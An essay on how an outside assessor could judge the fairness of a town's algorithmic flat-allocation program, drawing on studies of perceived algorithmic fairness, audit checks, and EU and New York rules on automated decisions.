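Suppose a town uses a program to rank applicants for flats by need. An official approves each decision, and applicants who are turned down can appeal. The town asks an outside assessor whether this process treats people fairly.

The assessor should ask applicants directly, including those who were turned down or gave up halfway, and, if possible, people who needed a flat but never applied. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) instead asked staff at Kiva, a non-profit through which people make small loans to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, and so affects which borrowers get money.

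The researchers held three workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments. They worked through realistic examples, such as which loans a new lender should see, and then chose indicators of fairness. Their ideas covered treatment and process as well as results. One employee wanted to rotate loans through the best positions on the page, as some farmers' markets rotate their stalls. Others worried that lenders would favour borrowers with smiling photographs.

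This is a good way to discover what an organisation could measure, but no borrowers took part. The researchers explain that including them would have raised practical, linguistic and ethical difficulties. One of the employees' most popular indicators was how many lenders kept lending. That helps borrowers as a group, but Kiva also needs it to stay in business, and a borrower might have cared more about how her photograph presented her. The town could hold similar workshops with applicants, then turn their concerns into a questionnaire for everyone else.

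A questionnaire from another country may contain the wrong questions. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) presents a bilingual questionnaire for Bangladeshi students, with local examples such as ride-sharing and beauty filters. It covers how fair students think an algorithm is, how they notice that it may be unfair, and what control over it they expect. The town's assessor could ask applicants the same things about a decision they have actually received.

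The assessor should survey the same applicants twice, asking about the rule before they learn the result and about their treatment afterwards. Asking about the rule again in the second survey would also show how much applicants' opinions of it changed after they were rejected.

### Which choices to offer and what to record

An applicant who rates the program 4 out of 7 might prefer it to every realistic alternative, or to none. The assessor should therefore ask people to choose between processes the town could run, and describe the drawbacks of each. For example, applicants could choose between the present system and one in which they speak to an official first but wait three weeks longer. The assessor should also tell them how often each process makes mistakes and how often appeals succeed.

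Wang and colleagues aimed for about 1,400 participants to detect how one feature changed the value of another. A town with 300 applicants can't run that kind of study, but it can describe three complete processes and ask people to rank them. Applicants should also be able to say they would rather not apply.

Appeals are the most obvious behaviour to record, but applicants who don't appeal may still reject the decision. The assessor could send a random half of the rejected applicants a one-page appeal form with the decision letter, and leave the others to request the usual form. Suppose 30 in 100 appeal when they are sent the form, and 5 in 100 when they have to request it. Then about 25 of every 95 applicants who didn't appeal in the second group would have done so if they had been sent the form, so their silence didn't mean they accepted the decision.

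Application numbers are even less informative. In the job seekers' survey, 7.8% of participants doubted that employers had the right to use AI in this way but still intended to apply to employers that did. People who need a flat will probably put up with even more. Recording when applicants withdraw would be more useful, since many withdrawals just after a particular question would suggest a problem with that question.

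The assessor could also record whether applicants cooperate, for example by sending documents on time or reporting changes that lower their priority. To find out whether the process affects cooperation, the town would need to randomly vary part of the process, such as whether applicants get a phone call explaining how the program works.

### What to check without asking applicants

Applicants can't see most of what the program does, and the town's description of it may be wrong. Each main claim in that description therefore needs a separate test.

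| What the town tells applicants | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| The program ranks people by need | Experienced officials rank a random sample of files without seeing the program's ranking |
| It doesn't disadvantage any group | The assessor compares how often it makes mistakes about each group |
| An official makes the final decision | The assessor adds some files with deliberately wrong rankings and counts how many she corrects |
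| Applicants can appeal | The assessor counts how many appeals change the decision, and how long they take |
| The letter gives the real reasons | The assessor changes the stated reason in a copy of the file and sees whether the ranking changes |

The test of the official matters because job seekers valued having a human decide more than any other feature of the process. An office can easily provide this in name only, and an official who approves every planted mistake is not making the decision. Wang and colleagues cite research that found human reviewers can defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check.

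An assessment should test a system's explanations as well as its results. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of over 300 publications, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) describe two loan applicants who differ only in the group they belong to. Both get their loans, but the model counts debt more heavily against one applicant and income more heavily in favour of the other. A check of the results alone would miss this difference.

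Popoola and Sheppard report that researchers have tricked widely used explanation tools into making a discriminatory model look fair. They conclude that no tool that explains a model only from the outside, after it has made its decisions, can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. Changing one fact in a person's file and running the model again is a more direct test, although it can miss effects that appear only when several facts change together.

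### One program, four findings

Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, propose that a fair algorithmic system must both pass formal checks and satisfy the people it judges. Their framework is at an early stage and has no data yet. An office that adopts it still has to decide what to do when a system passes one test but fails the other.

Suppose the assessor calls the program sound if it meets a standard, set beforehand, on the checks in the table above. The assessment then has four possible findings, and each requires a different response.

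| | Applicants are mostly satisfied | Many applicants are dissatisfied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The program is sound** | Keep it, and repeat the checks | Find out what they object to before changing anything |
| **The program is unsound** | Fix it, reopen past cases and tell those affected | Stop using it for rejections, and use the complaints to find the fault |

If the program is sound and even losing applicants are mostly satisfied, the town mainly needs to repeat the checks, especially after a software update. It should also look for people who never applied, because the ratings don't include their opinions.

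If the program is sound but applicants dislike it, the assessor should ask them how they think it works. Lindermayr and colleagues expect people to judge a system by their mental picture of it, which may be wrong. If many applicants believe the program counts their nationality against them, the town can publish test results showing that it doesn't. But if they understand the program and object that nobody speaks to them, publishing test results won't help. The town should then consider offering a conversation, and the assessor should consider whether the list of checks was too short. If applicants are unhappy mainly because 1,000 people applied for 50 flats, the town needs more flats.

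Now suppose the program treats "no fixed address" as missing information, and so ranks people who sleep in their cars below people in cramped flats. The officials are kind, the letters are clear, and most applicants give high ratings. The town should still correct the program, rank the applicants again and tell anyone who lost a flat because of the mistake, even though this will probably lower the ratings. The same would apply if the town had manipulated people into being satisfied. The town should run the checks on a fixed schedule, because few people complain about this kind of fault and it can easily go unnoticed.

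If applicants are unhappy with the same faulty program, their complaints may help locate the fault. An assessor who sorted the complaints by housing situation would notice how many came from people without an address. The town should stop rejecting applicants based on the ranking until it has fixed the program. It shouldn't start by training officials to be more courteous, because that might only make people happier with wrong decisions.

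The same program can be sound for some applicants and unsound for others. If 20 of the 1,000 applicants sleep in their cars, the program could be wrong about all 20 and still be right about 98% of applicants and satisfy most of them. So the assessor should reach a separate finding for each group, at least where groups differ in how they live or in the information the program has about them.

### What the law requires

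The main laws on automated decisions require a process to have specific features, but none of the three provisions below requires anyone to find out whether applicants think it is fair.

| Law | Which decisions it covers | What the person can ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions by a machine alone, with legal or similarly significant effects | A human to intervene, and a chance to contest the decision |
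| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a human decides | An explanation |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Hiring decisions that use certain automated tools | An alternative process, which the employer can refuse |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but even then the person can generally ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards are close to the appeal that job seekers wanted. Job seekers valued having a human decider even more, but Article 22 doesn't apply if a human really makes the decision, so an employer who introduces one may no longer have to offer the other safeguards under this article.

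Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap, because it also covers decisions by humans who rely on an AI system's output. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision (springlex, *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, 2024). The right applies only if the decision affects a person in a way that "they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so the person's own view helps determine whether they have it.

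The article covers most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education and access to essential services among the annex's fields. The town's program would probably fall under access to essential services.

It is less clear when people can start using this right. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act generally applies. An amending law published on EUR-Lex in 2026 postponed the main rules for the listed high-risk systems, including the requirement for human oversight, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in a postponed section, so a company could argue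 that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

New York City's law requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias and to notify candidates. Wang and colleagues point out that the notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one. The law therefore guarantees the bias audit, the feature that job seekers valued least, but not the opt-out, which they valued almost twice as much.

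Audits are still useful, because an auditor with all the records can check whether a tool rejects more women than men, which a rejected applicant can't tell from her own letter. People may undervalue a safeguard they never see working. But the job seekers' choices are a reason to add rights that individuals can use, since an audit gives a rejected applicant no way to reopen her own case.

### When people prefer a less accurate process

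If towns and employers follow people's preferences, they may choose processes that make more mistakes. Job seekers valued having a human decider about as much as a fall in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Suppose an employer replaces an AI system that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants with a human who wrongly rejects 30%. Taken at face value, the figures imply that job seekers would like the two about equally, but the human would wrongly reject another 200 of every 1,000 qualified applicants. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which human intervention did make automated decisions less accurate.

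An employer could keep the accurate AI system that wrongly rejects 10%, and may be able to make it popular by adding an appeal and an explanation. Together, these were worth 0.284 in the job seekers' choices, slightly more than a human decider. Adding the two figures is reasonable because the features had little effect on each other's value. But an appeal can introduce new mistakes, especially in housing, where giving a flat to someone who appeals means that somebody else doesn't get it.

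People may also want a human to decide because they assume that humans make fewer mistakes. The job seekers could request a human assessment from the start, but they never learned how accurate it was. The town's assessor can avoid this problem by telling applicants the error rate of each process. Applicants who still prefer an official, knowing that she makes more mistakes than the program, show that they care about more than accuracy.

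Even an informed preference shouldn't justify an unlimited number of mistakes. As with the score based on which inputs people accept, the town could set a minimum standard of accuracy and let applicants choose among the processes that meet it. Suppose the program alone makes 4 mistakes per 100 applicants, the program combined with a conversation makes 5, and an official alone makes 15. If the town allows no more than 6, applicants can choose either of the first two processes but not the official alone.

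The best argument for letting applicants speak to somebody first, even if this leads to more mistakes, is that they bear the risk themselves. If each of them faces the same extra 1% chance of a wrong decision, and they know this and still want the conversation, the town has little reason to overrule them. But if most of the extra mistakes affect applicants who speak the official's language badly, the others are choosing a conversation that mainly puts those applicants at risk. The town should then provide interpreters or keep the more accurate process.
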